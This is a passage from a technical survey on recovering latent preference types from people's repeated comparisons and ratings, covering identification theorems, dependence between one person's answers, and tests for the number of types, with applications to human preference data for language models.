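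Suitable cuts exist whenever the distributions are independent. If some weighted sum of the types' distribution functions equals zero at every cut in an initial set, independence guarantees a point where that sum is not zero, and we can add a cut there. Each new cut removes at least one dimension from the set of weighted sums that vanish at every cut, so none is left after at most r additions. Kruskal's theorem then gives the shares and the probability of every bin.

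To learn a type's distribution function at another point t, the analyst adds t as one more cut and applies the theorem again. The types' rows at the original cuts differ, so the analyst can use them to match types across rounds. Further questions work the same way. For question 4, the analyst combines it with questions 1 and 2 and uses the distributions for question 1 to match the types to those already found.

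Linear independence is easier to satisfy with ratings than with comparisons. Suppose enthusiasts mostly rate an item 5, skeptics mostly rate it 1, and moderates mostly rate it 3. The moderates' average lies halfway between the other two, which caused a problem earlier for types on a line. But no mixture of enthusiasts and skeptics would mostly answer 3, so the three distributions are linearly independent. They would be dependent only if the moderates answered like enthusiasts half the time and like skeptics the other half.

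Allman and colleagues also extend the theorem to three blocks of answers. The blocks must be independent of each other given the type, but answers within a block may depend on one another. For example, a study could show several items on each screen and assume independence only between screens. As with comparisons, the distributions of one of the three answers need only differ from type to type.

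An analyst cannot observe the types' distributions, but Allman and colleagues restate the condition in terms of data. The joint distribution of two answers has rank r if r is the smallest number of terms needed to write it as a sum of products, each a function of one answer times a function of the other. These functions may take negative values. Three answers identify the r types if every question belongs to at least one pair whose joint distribution has rank r. For two types, this is Hall and Zhou's requirement that answers be dependent. Tests for the number of types use the same rank.

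Hall, Neeman and colleagues had already claimed that for any number of types r, some minimum number of answers is always enough for identification. Allman and colleagues found significant gaps in the proof, because the algebra allows exceptional cases that the earlier work did not address. The required number of answers also grew roughly like r log r, while the new theorem needs three answers regardless of the number of types.

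### Panels, covariates and misreports

In panel data the third answer may be a choice in a later period, and the options can change between periods. Kasahara and Shimotsu (2009), in *Nonparametric Identification of Finite Mixture Models of Dynamic Discrete Choices*, showed how these changes can help identify more types. Suppose a shopper decides in each period whether to buy a product. Three of these yes-or-no answers at one price can identify only two types. But if the price varies, each type has a purchase probability at every price. The list of these probabilities can be as long as the number of prices, so it can have many independent entries, while a single answer has only two.

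Three periods are enough in their simple case if the covariates, such as price, take at least as many values as there are types and shift the types' choice probabilities in sufficiently different ways. Suppose three types buy with probabilities of 20%, 40% and 60% at a high price, and a low price adds ten points for each type. The middle type's probability is then the average of the other two at both prices, and adding more prices that shift all three types equally won't help. If the low price instead raises the probabilities to 30%, 70% and 65%, the middle type's probability is no longer the average of the other two at that price.

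A covariate here corresponds to the pair of items in a comparison study, and the result resembles the earlier one for people who answer different triples of pairs. Kasahara and Shimotsu's simple case also assumes that the covariates evolve the same way for every type. This holds automatically when a study draws the pairs at random, but it may fail in browsing records, because people choose what they look at and their choice can depend on their type.

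They also allow a person's last choice to influence the next one, which breaks conditional independence. The types remain identifiable if the process is stationary and only the most recent period matters, but a panel then needs about six periods. To see how six can substitute for three independent answers, keep only the people whose records show the same answer a in periods 1, 3 and 5. Write f_k(b|a) for the probability that type k gives answer b right after answer a. The probability of the sequence a, b, a, c, a, d for type k is the probability of starting with a, multiplied by

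[f_k(b|a) f_k(a|b)] × [f_k(c|a) f_k(a|c)] × f_k(d|a).

Each factor contains only one of the free answers b, c and d, so these answers, separated by the fixed ones, behave like three independent measurements. The drawbacks are that the analyst learns the most from a fraction of the sample and, with yes-or-no answers, still needs covariates to distinguish more than two types. In the 2006 working-paper version, Kasahara and Shimotsu also developed an estimator, a logit whose index is a flexible series of terms in the covariates, and derived its convergence rate.

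The three measurements can be of different kinds. In 2008 the econometrician Yingyao Hu studied surveys in which people misreport a category, such as their level of education. The true category is the latent type. The three measurements are the reported category, an outcome such as income, and an instrument, which is a variable related to the true category but uninformative about the report or the outcome once that category is known. Hu's solution uses the same matrix calculation as the earlier example with two types and three comparisons, where the eigenvectors were (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.8). If the first answer in that example were a survey response about liking short replies, the eigenvectors would mean that 90% of the people who really like short replies say they like them, as do 20% of the people who don't.

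In Hu's setting, the types can also be named if people are more likely to report their true category than any other, because the largest entry of each eigenvector then shows which category that eigenvector describes. His estimator replaces the probabilities in the matrices with sample frequencies. Hu reported that it performed well in simulations and in an empirical illustration.

Stéphane Bonhomme, Koen Jochmans and Jean-Marc Robin turned the eigenvalue argument into a general estimator for repeated measurements in 2016. Their method assumes that a person's answers are independent draws from one distribution, as when a study picks the questions at random. It proceeds in these steps:

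1. Choose a set of functions of an answer, such as indicators for bins, and average the products of these functions over the first two answers. This gives a matrix of rank r.
2. Rescale the matrix so that it becomes the r × r identity matrix.
3. Compute the same averages again, weighted by each function of the third answer in turn, and apply the same rescaling. In unlimited data, one rotation makes all the resulting matrices diagonal.
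4. In a finite sample, no rotation does this exactly, so find the one that makes the entries off the diagonals as small as possible overall.
5. Use the rotation to give each answer a weight for each type, and estimate the types' distributions from the weighted answers.

Using many functions of the third answer makes the method less fragile. For example, two types may be equally likely to give an answer below 1/2 and so have equal eigenvalues for that function, but they will differ on another function. In simulations by Bonhomme and his coauthors, the confidence intervals contained the true values about as often as they should, even in small samples.

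### From types to a continuum of tastes

All these results assume a finite number of types whose members are alike. Hall and Zhou warn about imposing two types on a trait that varies continuously. Suppose each person picks the first-named item with their own probability s, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and their answers are independent given s. An analyst assigns people with s above 1/2 to type 1. Members of type 1 pick the first-named item 75% of the time, so if answers were independent within the type, two answers would both favor it 56.3% of the time. The actual figure is 58.3%, because members with a high s tend to pick it on both questions. Hall and Zhou show that in some models with such variation within types, the parameters cannot be recovered from any amount of data, however many answers each person gives.

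Another option is to drop the types and estimate the distribution of tastes, which requires a formula for how taste affects answers. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) uses one that is common in work on language models. Each response has an embedding, which is a list of d numbers. A person's taste is a unit vector θ with d entries, and their utility from a response with embedding φ is the inner product θ·φ. Offered two responses, they pick the first if θ·q ≥ 0, where q is the first response's embedding minus the second's.

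Ge and colleagues assume that the researcher can find a pair of responses for any direction q. With one comparison per person, the researcher can then recover the mean taste. For a person with taste θ, the directions that get a "yes" fill the half of the space centered on θ, and by symmetry their average points along θ. If the directions are random and a "no" counts as zero, the average of answer times q is c_d times the mean taste, where c_d is a known constant (1/π in two dimensions, 1/4 in three). Because utility is linear, the mean taste is enough to choose the response with the highest average utility.

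But the mean can hide disagreement. If half the population has tastes near θ and half near −θ, every comparison splits evenly, so the researcher cannot distinguish a response that leaves everyone indifferent from one that half the people love and half hate. A second comparison by the same person identifies the second moments of taste, which give the variance of utility for any response. Similarly, k comparisons per person identify the first k moments.

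Ge and colleagues then prove the stronger result that two comparisons per person identify the entire distribution of tastes, however complicated it is. In two dimensions, tastes are angles on a circle, and we can write their distribution as a sum of waves cos θ, cos 2θ, cos 3θ and so on, plus the corresponding sines, where θ now stands for the angle. A single comparison measures the share of people in a half circle. The even waves, such as cos 2θ, take the same value at opposite points, so they add up to zero over any half circle and do not affect that share, while the odd waves do. One comparison per person thus reveals the population averages of all the odd waves but none of the even ones.

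Two comparisons by the same person reveal the average of a product of any two odd waves, and these products contain the even ones:

cos θ · cos θ = 1/2 + (1/2) cos 2θ

cos θ · cos 3θ = (1/2) cos 2θ + (1/2) cos 4θ

The first line gives the average of cos 2θ, the second then gives the average of cos 4θ, and so on. The averages of all the waves determine the distribution. In higher dimensions, the same argument works with functions called spherical harmonics in place of the waves.

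For example, suppose one population consists of four clusters of the same size and shape, with tastes less than 15° from the directions 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, and another is spread evenly around the circle. Any one comparison splits both populations 50–50, and the second moments of taste are also the same. Suppose the researcher then asks each person two questions whose directions are 60° apart. In the evenly spread population, two thirds of people give the same answer to both, whichever directions the researcher picks. In the clustered population, everyone gives the same answer to both if the directions are 15° and 75°, but only half do if they are −30° and 30°.

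### Why two answers are enough here

Two answers per person cannot distinguish unrestricted types from the rotated versions described earlier, because any set of choice probabilities is an acceptable type. Linear utilities rule out the rotations. A person with taste θ says yes to exactly half of all directions, the half centered on θ, and a rotation would turn these half-circle patterns into patterns that no taste can produce. The researcher already knows how each taste answers every question, so the only unknown is the distribution of tastes. The share of people who give a particular pair of answers is linear in this distribution. Two answers per person are enough to recover it, because the products of two answers, as functions of taste, span enough functions to determine it. Two fixed rankings needed only two answers for a similar reason.

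The conclusion therefore depends on the formula being correct. If utility is not linear in the embedding, the same calculations may still produce a distribution of tastes, but a wrong one. A third answer per person would provide a check, because the distribution estimated from two answers predicts how often each pattern of three should occur. The researcher also needs pairs of responses that differ in every direction of the embedding. If the available pairs differ only along some dimensions, the answers contain no information about tastes along the others. Ge and colleagues leave open the case where the available pairs are limited.

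Noise in the answers makes fine detail hard to measure. Ge and colleagues state that two answers are still enough if people follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of picking the first response is 1/(1 + e^(−θ·q)). However, if θ and q both have length one, this probability only ranges from 27% to 73%. In two dimensions, the first wave is then 37% as strong in the answers as it would be without noise, and the third is about 2% as strong. The required sample grows with the inverse square of the strength, so measuring the third wave takes roughly 2,000 times as many people as it would without noise.

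Even without noise, extracting everything from two answers per person can require a very large sample. Ge and colleagues prove how many people are enough to estimate the fourth moments of taste with a given accuracy. That number grows like d² (times a logarithm) if each person answers four questions, and like (d + 1)^14 if each answers two. With ten dimensions, those factors are 100 and about 380 trillion. These are upper bounds, and the second may be far above the true requirement, but embeddings usually have hundreds of dimensions, which makes both factors much larger. Estimating the second moments from two answers takes far fewer people, and the sufficient number grows only slightly faster than d.

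Asking about strength of preference can replace the second comparison. Suppose a survey asks whether one response is much better, and a person answers yes only if θ·q is at least some threshold between 0 and 1. Ge and colleagues prove that one such answer per person identifies the whole distribution for almost every threshold, if the researcher can control the length of q as well as its direction. The people who say yes now fill less than half the circle, so the even waves no longer cancel. Some thresholds still cannot distinguish certain populations. At a threshold of 1/2, the yes answers come from an arc of 120°, and if a population consists of three identical clusters 120° apart, every such arc contains exactly a third of the people, as it would if tastes were spread evenly. Thresholds close to one that fails in this way give a weak signal, and Ge and colleagues do not yet have a bound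 on the number of people this design needs.

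## When one person's judgments are not independent

Nearly every result so far assumes that a person's answers are independent once we know their type. The assumption fails if something besides the type carries over from one answer to another, such as a habit of clicking the left-hand option or a strong reaction to one item. The leftover correlation can then look like evidence of types that don't exist.

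### Comparisons read off one ranking

A researcher can collect judgments quickly by asking each person to rank several items and then splitting the ranking into comparisons. *Learning Mixed Multinomial Logit Model from Ordinal Data* states in a footnote that independence is "effectively true" for comparisons taken from one ranking, provided the pairs are distinct. It justifies this by a property associated with Duncan Luce, which is that in a multinomial logit model, the odds of choosing one item over another do not depend on which other items are available.

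One person's answers can be dependent even when everyone belongs to the same type. Suppose each person compares three equally good items, a, b and c, according to a ranking, with all six rankings equally likely. Item a beats both b and c with probability 1/3, whereas the probability would be 1/4 if the answers were independent. Someone who ranks a above b has probably ranked a high, and so ranks a above c with probability 2/3. Luce's property doesn't rule this out, because it guarantees only that a beats b half the time whether or not c is in the ranking.

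For any scores, the probability that a beats both b and c exceeds the product of the separate probabilities by

w_a w_b w_c / [(w_a + w_b + w_c)(w_a + w_b)(w_a + w_c)],

which is always positive. With scores of 100, 10 and 1, the excess is less than one percentage point whichever item the two pairs share. The dependence therefore matters mainly for items that people find about equally good.

The footnote is correct for pairs that have no item in common. The multinomial logit model is equivalent to a person adding an independent random amount to the logarithm of each item's score and ranking the items by the totals. The answer to (a,b) depends only on the amounts for a and b, and the answer to (c,d) only on those for c and d, so the two answers are independent. For example, with four equally good items, 6 of the 24 orders put a above b and c above d, which is a quarter, the same as for two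 independent coin flips.

Under this procedure, a person's answers are conditionally independent if the person draws new random amounts for every question, but if the person draws the amounts once and keeps them, all the answers follow one ranking.

### How one type comes to look like two

We code an answer as +1 if a wins and −1 otherwise. For three equally good items, the average product of the answers to (a,b) and (a,c) should be 0 under conditional independence, but it is 1/3 if both answers come from a single ranking of the items. Two equally large types would also produce 1/3 if a won 79% of the time for one type and 21% for the other. In general, if everyone is indifferent but two answers have a correlation of ρ, the data look like two equal halves with win probabilities of (1 + √ρ)/2 and (1 − √ρ)/2. Even a correlation of 0.04 looks like two types with win probabilities of 60% and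 40%.

A third judgment may not reveal the mistake. If people rank four equally good items and we record their comparisons of a with b, c and d, a wins all three 25% of the time. A model with the two false types also gives 25%, and it gives the correct probability for every other combination of the three answers. With five items, a wins all four of its comparisons 20% of the time, while the model gives 19.4%. A study would need thousands of people to detect this difference.

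Item a's random amount determines its chance of beating any equally good item, and across people this chance is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Hall and Zhou use the same even spread when they warn about forcing two types on a continuous trait. In general, r suitably chosen types can reproduce the first 2r − 1 moments of this spread, by Gauss's rule for numerical integration. An analyst who adds a third type to fix the misfit at four judgments will therefore get a perfect fit up to five judgments.

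Comparisons that form a triangle are more revealing. Independent answers about three equally good items form a cycle (a beats b, b beats c, c beats a, or the reverse) a quarter of the time, but answers that follow a ranking never do. If we code the answers to (a,b), (b,c) and (c,a) as +1 when the first-named item wins and −1 otherwise, rankings give all three covariances the value −1/3. A mixture of two types, each answering independently, cannot make all three negative. Each covariance is then q_1 q_2 times the product of the types' differences on the two comparisons, so the product of all three covariances cannot be negative.

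The problem shrinks as the number of items grows. If a study draws each person's pairs at random from all pairs of n items, two of their pairs share an item with probability 4/(n + 1), which is 80% for four items and 4% for 99. *Learning Mixed Multinomial Logit Model from Ordinal Data* gives an example with two equally large types whose scores lie between 1 and 2. With high probability, the two patterns that reveal the types in the table of second moments have strengths (singular values) between 0.017N and 0.02N, where N is the number of possible pairs. If the study uses all pairs but takes the answers from rankings, the dependence adds a false pattern with a strength of roughly n/3. The false pattern is about as strong as the real ones when there are 30 to 40 items, but the real ones dominate as n increases further because N grows with the square of n.

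### How steady people's answers are

When people answer the same question twice, their choices often don't fit one fixed ranking. *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments* (Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues, 2026) reports reruns of eight published studies in which people choose between two profiles, such as two candidates for office, with randomly assigned attributes. After five choices, each respondent saw the first pair again with left and right switched. Excluding people who failed an attention check, respondents made the same choice 77% of the time on average, with a range of 73.0% to 80.7% across studies. None of the 9,472 respondents in the whole project reported noticing a repeated question. In a separate survey with a gap of about a week, agreement was 79.5%, so there is no sign that the short gap inflated it.

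Clayton and colleagues interpret these figures as error. If every respondent has a definite preference and independently reports the opposite with probability τ each time, two answers agree with probability 1 − 2τ(1 − τ). Agreement of 77% then implies that about 13% of answers are wrong. But members of a Bradley–Terry type that chooses one option with probability 87% would also repeat themselves 77% of the time.

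Evidence on language model responses is thinner and more varied. *PARIKSHA* (2024), which compared human and automated evaluations of language models, repeated 10% of the comparisons with the options flipped and found that human answers were over 90% consistent on average. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons three days later and preferred the same response 68% of the time, with a margin of error of at least ten points because the sample was small. Consistency was low when people had originally called one response only slightly better, as expected if they were nearly indifferent.

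In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched two datasets for similar prompts rated by the same person. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains language models on such judgments.) The two scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale in 19.9% of the 683 pairs of ratings from PRISM and 35.7% of the 673 from PluriHarms. The PluriHarms figure overstates how inconsistent people are, because four of its seven pairs of prompts differ in meaning. For the three equivalent pairs of prompts, 29.2% of rating pairs differed by more than 15 points.

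One person in PRISM rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average. An analyst who fits types to these ratings could therefore mistake inconsistent annotators for a lenient type.

### Position, fatigue and shared context

Position usually has a small effect when people choose between two responses. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), annotators favored the second response by a margin of 5.1%, possibly because stronger models had written more of the second responses. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), which randomized the order, people chose the second response almost exactly half the time. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) reports no significant bias either. Position can have a larger effect in longer lists. When people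 picked from four, seven or ten options in *A simple satisficing model*, they tended to choose options further to the right less often, and the decline was steeper for the longer lists.

People with opposite habits can still average out to 50%. Suppose 10% of people always pick the second response and everyone else is indifferent. If the study always shows items in the same order, any two answers from the same person have a covariance of 0.09, and the 10% look like a type with strong preferences. If we code answers by item rather than by position, randomizing the order separately for each question reduces the covariance to zero. The 10% then look indifferent, and the only harm is that they pull the averages toward 50%.

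Fatigue and learning raise a similar issue because they can change both people's tastes and the amount of noise in their answers. Czajkowski, Giergiczny and Greene (2014), who make this point, describe the evidence on order effects as mixed. In *Balancing the rota*, nurses made 12 choices between shift patterns. They became more reluctant to lose whole weekends off as they went along, while their preferences about pay and night work stayed fairly stable. Allowing for the position of the task improved the fit only slightly. *How Much Credence Does It Take?*, a Swedish study of beef preferences, gave each respondent 22 choices. It justifies this number partly by citing *Not bored yet* (Hess, Hensher and Daly, 2012), which found no fatigue effects in five datasets.

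Fatigue creates almost no correlation between answers if everyone tires at the same rate and the order of questions is random, but it does create correlation if some people tire much more than others. Suppose that half the people have an average answer of 0.8 on every question, and the other half, who prefer the same items but are careless, have an average of 0.4. The covariance is then 0.04 for every pair of questions. An analyst will find two types, which are real in that their choice probabilities differ, but both types prefer the same items.

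Shared context can also create correlation. Lee and Gu (2026), in *Beyond Local Independence*, note that answers to survey questions on the same topic or with similar wording may remain dependent even among people in the same political subgroup. The same problem arises in a preference dataset when one person compares response A with B and then with C. For example, if the person dislikes a joke in A, it will count against A in both comparisons.

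A wish to appear consistent has a similar effect. If people who are indifferent between two items copy their earlier answer 20% of the time when asked again and otherwise answer afresh, their two answers have a correlation of 0.2. Two equally common types with win probabilities of 72% and 28% would produce about the same correlation.

### Checking for dependence

Statisticians who fit latent types to survey answers call the method latent class analysis and the independence assumption local independence. Their most direct check compares each observed second moment with the value the fitted types predict, Σ_k q_k P_ke P_kf. A large difference, or residual, means the types don't explain the correlation between the two answers. *AI Cartography* (2026) applies the same check to a related model with continuous hidden traits, using an index that grows with the evidence for a residual correlation.

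Residuals can reveal dependence only if each person gives more answers than are needed to estimate the types. With two types and three judgments, the model has seven unknowns to fit seven free pattern probabilities, so it can fit dependent answers with zero residuals. This is why the false types in the ranking example fit so well.

A second difficulty is that few people may answer any particular combination of questions. Suppose 10,000 people each answer five of the 45 pairs formed by ten items. Only about 100 people answer any two given pairs, so the standard error of the second moment of those two answers is about 0.1. Each person's five answers form ten combinations of two, and on average about 3.6 of these share an item. If we code the answers by whether the shared item wins and average the residuals over these combinations, the standard error falls to about 0.005. We can do the same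 for consecutive questions or questions that use the same prompt.

Repeating a question tests whether people within a type have different preferences. If a type has a win probability of 60% on some pair, its members should repeat their answer 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). If they do so 77% of the time, either they remember their first answer or the type combines people with different tastes. Switching the sides on which the options appear and asking several other questions before the repeat makes memory a less likely explanation. Repeated questions and questions in which one option is better in every respect are the two most common validity tests in choice experiments, according to *The Sensitivity and Specificity of Repeated and Dominant Choice Tasks*. Among the tests applied to 55 datasets in *The Internal Validity of Discrete Choice Experiment Data*, the test of people's stability failed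 most often.

These tests miss some kinds of dependence. In an example from Ghafouri and colleagues, one annotator reads "helpful" as "informative" and another reads it as "emotionally supportive". Both may answer consistently, so the data can reveal two groups but not whether they differ in taste or only in how they read the word. If they differ only in how they read it, clearer instructions might have made them agree.

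Splitting each person's answers into an early half and a late half can reveal changes over time. In *Valuing informal carers’ quality of life using best-worst scaling*, the last four of eight questions repeated the first four, which let the researchers test whether people became more or less consistent. An analyst looking for types can also compare second moments within the early half with those between the halves. If types are fixed, the two should be equal for the same pair of questions, but if tastes change, the moments between the halves will be smaller.

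### Designs and models that allow for dependence

When answers conflict with the model because a person's pairs share items, a better first step than adding types is to choose pairs for each person that have no items in common. Adding types until the residuals vanish inflates their number. With separate pairs, we can still estimate all the scores. For two types and six items, some people could answer (a,b), (c,d) and (e,f), which is enough to identify each type's share of people and both types' preferences on these pairs. Others could answer (b,c) and (e,f), and the rest (d,e) and (a,b). The average answer to (b,c) and the average product of the answers to (b,c) and (e,f) give two linear equations for the two types' preferences on (b,c), and (d,e) works the same way. Together, these pairs connect all six items.

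Dependence within a group of answers is harmless if we treat the group as a single composite answer, as before, so we can use rankings. Suppose each person ranks three items, then three others, then three more. The rankings share no items, so they are independent given the type, and each has six possible outcomes. If a type can have any ranking probabilities, three such rankings generically identify up to eight types by Kruskal's condition, because 6 + 6 + 6 = 2 × 8 + 2. Bradley–Terry types restrict these probabilities, so they require the numerical check described earlier.

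We can also model the dependence explicitly. *Dependent Latent Class Models* (2022) describes several ways to do this. One is to add a cross term, often called a direct effect, for two answers known to influence each other. In the ranking example, this term would make a twice as likely to win or lose both (a,b) and (a,c) as to win only one. With two types and four answers, two of which are known to depend on each other, the types are still generically identifiable, because the dependent answers form one block and the other two answers form a block each. Identification can fail when the dependence is more widespread, as in the earlier example where one answer influences all the others.

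Another approach inserts hidden variables between the type and the answers. *Latent Tree Analysis* (2016) describes models of this form. In a preference study, a hidden variable could be a person's reaction to a particular prompt, which depends on their type and affects all their answers about that prompt.

Lee and Gu estimate the types without knowing in advance which answers depend on each other. In their model, each answer depends on where a hidden normally distributed variable falls relative to fixed cutoffs. These variables may be correlated within a block of questions but not between blocks. The estimator first groups people by the main patterns in the table of answers. It then uses the correlations within each group to find the blocks, and estimates the finer structure inside each block. The method works because dependence within a block changes the noise in a person's answers but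 not the average answers of their type, and the noise averages out when there are many small blocks.

In Lee and Gu's application to the American National Election Studies, the blocks correspond to groups of questions on subjects such as political engagement and racism. The guarantees assume that everyone answers many questions and that the analyst already knows the number of types, so they are of little use for a study with three to five judgments per person.

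### Types that change during the study

People may also change their minds for good reasons. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), an annotator rated some images again after six months, and the agreement between the two rounds was only moderate (a weighted kappa of 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement). The changes were consistent with the annotator becoming more critical. This is only one person, but some drift is likely in a study that spans months.

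A hidden Markov model represents drift as movement between types. Between questions, a person stays in their current type or moves to another, with probabilities that depend only on the current type. Each answer depends only on the person's type at that moment. Allman and colleagues proved that, for r types and two possible answers, 2r − 1 consecutive answers per person generically identify the model, including the probabilities of moving between types. Fewer are needed when the scale has more options. With a five-point scale, three answers are enough for up to five types and five answers for up to 15.

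The proof groups the answers into those before the middle question, the middle answer itself, and those after it. Given a person's type at the middle question, the three groups are independent, so Kruskal's theorem applies. For example, suppose a study shows people random pairs of responses and records whether they pick the longer one. Two equally common types pick it 80% and 20% of the time, and people switch type with probability 10% between questions. With three questions, people who are the first type at the second question pick the longer response 80% of the time on that question but only 74% of the time on the first and third. For the other type, the figures are 20% and 26%. Applying the ordinary procedure for two fixed types to the three answers gives exactly these numbers. The gap between the types is 60 points on the second question and 48 on the others, a ratio of 0.8, and solving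 1 − 2s = 0.8 gives the switching probability s = 10%.

Drift can also be detected in longer records, because it makes the covariance between two answers fall as they get further apart. In this example, the covariance is 0.288 for consecutive answers and 0.118 for answers five questions apart, while fixed types with the same preferences would give 0.36 at any distance.

The theorem assumes that each type's answer probabilities are the same for every question, which holds here because the pairs are random. It also assumes that the share of people in each type stays constant over time, which fails if fatigue steadily moves people from a careful type to a careless one. The grouping still works in that case, but it identifies the shares and answer probabilities only at the middle question. If a person's current type doesn't help predict their next one, their answers are independent, and no number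 of answers will identify the types. If a person's next answer depends on their last answer as well as their type, the model doesn't apply. Kasahara and Shimotsu's method for fixed types, which needs about six periods, is a better starting point in that case.

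## Choosing the number of types

Kruskal's theorem and most of the results built on it assume that the analyst knows r, the number of types. In practice, the analyst usually has to estimate r from the same answers used to recover the types. Those answers can give a lower bound on r but rarely an upper bound, because a type can be too small or too similar to the others to detect.

### The rank of a table as a lower bound

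Suppose everyone answers the same four questions. As in Goodman's example, let T be the 4×4 table with the answers to questions 1 and 2 down the side and those to questions 3 and 4 across the top. By conditional independence,

T = q_1 u_1 v_1ᵀ + … + q_r u_r v_rᵀ,

where u_k lists type k's probabilities for the rows and v_k its probabilities for the columns. Each term has rank 1, so T has rank at most r. If the u_k are linearly independent and so are the v_k, the rank is exactly r.

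The rank also cannot exceed the number of rows or columns. Two comparisons give a 2×2 table, which can reveal at most two types, however many people answer. Two groups of two comparisons can reveal up to four types, and two groups of three can reveal up to eight. Kwon and Mbakop (2019), in *Estimation of the Number of Components of Non-Parametric Multivariate Finite Mixture Models*, saw this limit in data from two law school admission tests, each with five right-or-wrong questions answered by 1,000 people. They estimated two types for both tests from tables of single answers, but three for one of the tests after grouping the answers.

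Counting types takes fewer judgments than recovering them. Four judgments can be enough to prove that there are three types, but in Goodman's example four were too few to recover them.

The limit of two types applies when everyone answers the same two questions. If people compare different pairs of items, the analyst can cross two blocks of pairs, as in the earlier argument for three judgments. With at least r − 1 pairs in each block, the table of first and second moments can have rank r even if nobody answers more than two questions.

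The rank can be lower than r. In one example, there are four equally large types, and each gives its own fixed pair of answers to questions 1 and 2:

| Type | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes or no, 50–50 |
| 2 | yes | no | yes or no, 50–50 | no |
| 3 | no | no | no | yes or no, 50–50 |
| 4 | no | yes | yes or no, 50–50 | yes |

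On questions 3 and 4, types 1 and 3 together give each of the four answer patterns a quarter of the time, and so do types 2 and 4. The v_k are therefore linearly dependent, and the rank is 3. But no three types could produce this table, because some of the probabilities would have to be negative. Grouping questions 1 and 3 against questions 2 and 4 instead gives a rank of 4, so it is worth trying several groupings and taking the highest rank. Kasahara and Shimotsu (2013) proved in *Nonparametric Identification and Estimation of the Number of Components in Multivariate Mixtures* that if both groups have at least r possible outcomes, the rank falls below r only on a set of parameter values of measure zero.

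### Why every estimated table has full rank

Because of sampling noise, the rank of a table of counts can differ from the true rank. If everyone belongs to one type, the true 2×2 table for two questions has rank 1, but the table of counts has rank 1 only if the products of its two diagonals are equal. A table with 125 people in each cell has rank 1, but if one person changes one answer, the rank becomes 2.

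Analysts look at singular values, which measure the strength of the separate patterns that make up a table. The rank is the number of singular values above zero. By Weyl's inequality, sampling error moves each singular value by at most the largest singular value of the error itself. An observed value larger than that must reflect a real pattern, while a smaller one could be due to error alone.

Suppose 47.5% of people pick the first-named item with probability 0.8 on all four questions, and another 47.5% pick it with probability 0.2. The remaining 5% pick it with probability 0.8 on questions 1 and 3 and 0.2 on questions 2 and 4. The true 4×4 table of joint probabilities, with answers to questions 1 and 2 as rows and answers to questions 3 and 4 as columns, has singular values of 0.277, 0.171, 0.0143 and 0. The third would be zero without the 5% type.

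Suppose the population contains only the two large camps, in equal shares. By a normal approximation, the third singular value in a sample of 500 people then averages about 0.014, the same size as the true value above, and exceeds 0.023 in one sample out of 20. If we use 0.023 as the cutoff, we will miss the 5% type in most samples of 500 when it is present. With 5,000 people, the average falls to 0.0044 and the cutoff to 0.0073, and we will almost always find the type.

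A type of this size is easier to find if it is more distinctive. If its members always gave one pattern of answers that nobody else gives, on both groups of questions, its singular value would be 0.05. Similarity between types is a bigger obstacle than small size. The covariance between two answers is proportional to the product of the types' differences on the two questions, so if both differences are halved, measuring the covariance with the same relative precision takes 16 times as many people. If a small type's share is halved instead, it takes only about four times as many.

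In an example from Kwon and Mbakop, three types give a particular answer to each of four questions with probability 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3 respectively. A table of the joint probabilities of the answers to two questions and the answers to the other two has rank 3, which matches the number of types. But if the types are equally common, the table's third singular value is only 0.0007, and a study needs about 130,000 people just to bring the standard error of its estimate down to that size.

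### Rank tests

Kasahara and Shimotsu estimate the rank with a series of tests:

1. Divide the answers into two groups and estimate their table from the sample. If the answers are ratings, cut the scale into bins, one more than the largest number of types under consideration.
2. Start with r = 1. Set aside the r strongest patterns in the table and measure what is left in standard errors. The statistic, which Frank Kleibergen and Richard Paap proposed in 2006, approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with (s − r)(t − r) degrees of freedom if the true rank is r, where s and t are the numbers of rows and columns.
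3. If the statistic exceeds the critical value, raise r by one and repeat. The estimate is the first r that the test does not reject.

In the example with the 5% type, the test of r = 2 has four degrees of freedom and a critical value of 9.49 at the 5% level.

The estimate converges to the true rank as the sample grows if the analyst lowers the significance level towards zero at a suitable rate. With a fixed 5% level, the procedure overcounts in about 5% of large samples. Kasahara and Shimotsu's method can also combine the statistics from several groupings. In a simulation with eight answers per person, using the largest statistic over all 70 choices of four answers gave the true number of types much more often than using a typical single choice.

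Instead of testing, the analyst can choose the r that minimizes the statistic minus the product of a penalty and the degrees of freedom. The penalty is 2 in the version based on the Akaike information criterion (AIC), ln m in the Bayesian version (BIC), and 2 ln ln m in the Hannan–Quinn version (HQ). The rank chosen by BIC or HQ converges to the true rank. The rank chosen by AIC may not, and tends to be too high in large samples.

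### Singular-value thresholds

Kwon and Mbakop smooth the joint distribution of two ratings, instead of cutting the scale into bins, and count the singular values that are too large to be noise. The analyst chooses a probability δ, and they calculate a bound that the total sampling error exceeds with probability at most about δ. The estimated number of types is the number of positions j for which the square root of the sum of squared singular values from the jth largest down exceeds the bound.

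The probability that this rule overcounts is provably at most 2δ at any sample size. If the smallest nonzero singular value is more than twice the bound, the count is very likely to be correct. If that value is far below the bound, the rule will probably miss a type.

Kwon and Mbakop compared their rule with the procedures of Kasahara and Shimotsu on three equally common types that give two answers each on a continuous scale. In one design, the types' answers overlap, and the third singular value is only about 0.02. In the other, each type uses its own part of the scale. The table shows how often each method found exactly three types, with four bins per question for the rank methods:

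| Method | Overlapping types, 500 people | Overlapping types, 2,000 people | Separate types, 2,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank test, 5% level | 8% | 41% | 48% |
| AIC version | 22% | 61% | 49% |
| BIC version | 0.3% | 1% | 46% |
| HQ version | 3% | 23% | 46% |
| Threshold, δ = 0.05 | 0.4% | 39% | 100% |
| Threshold, δ = 0.4 | 11% | 82% | 97% |

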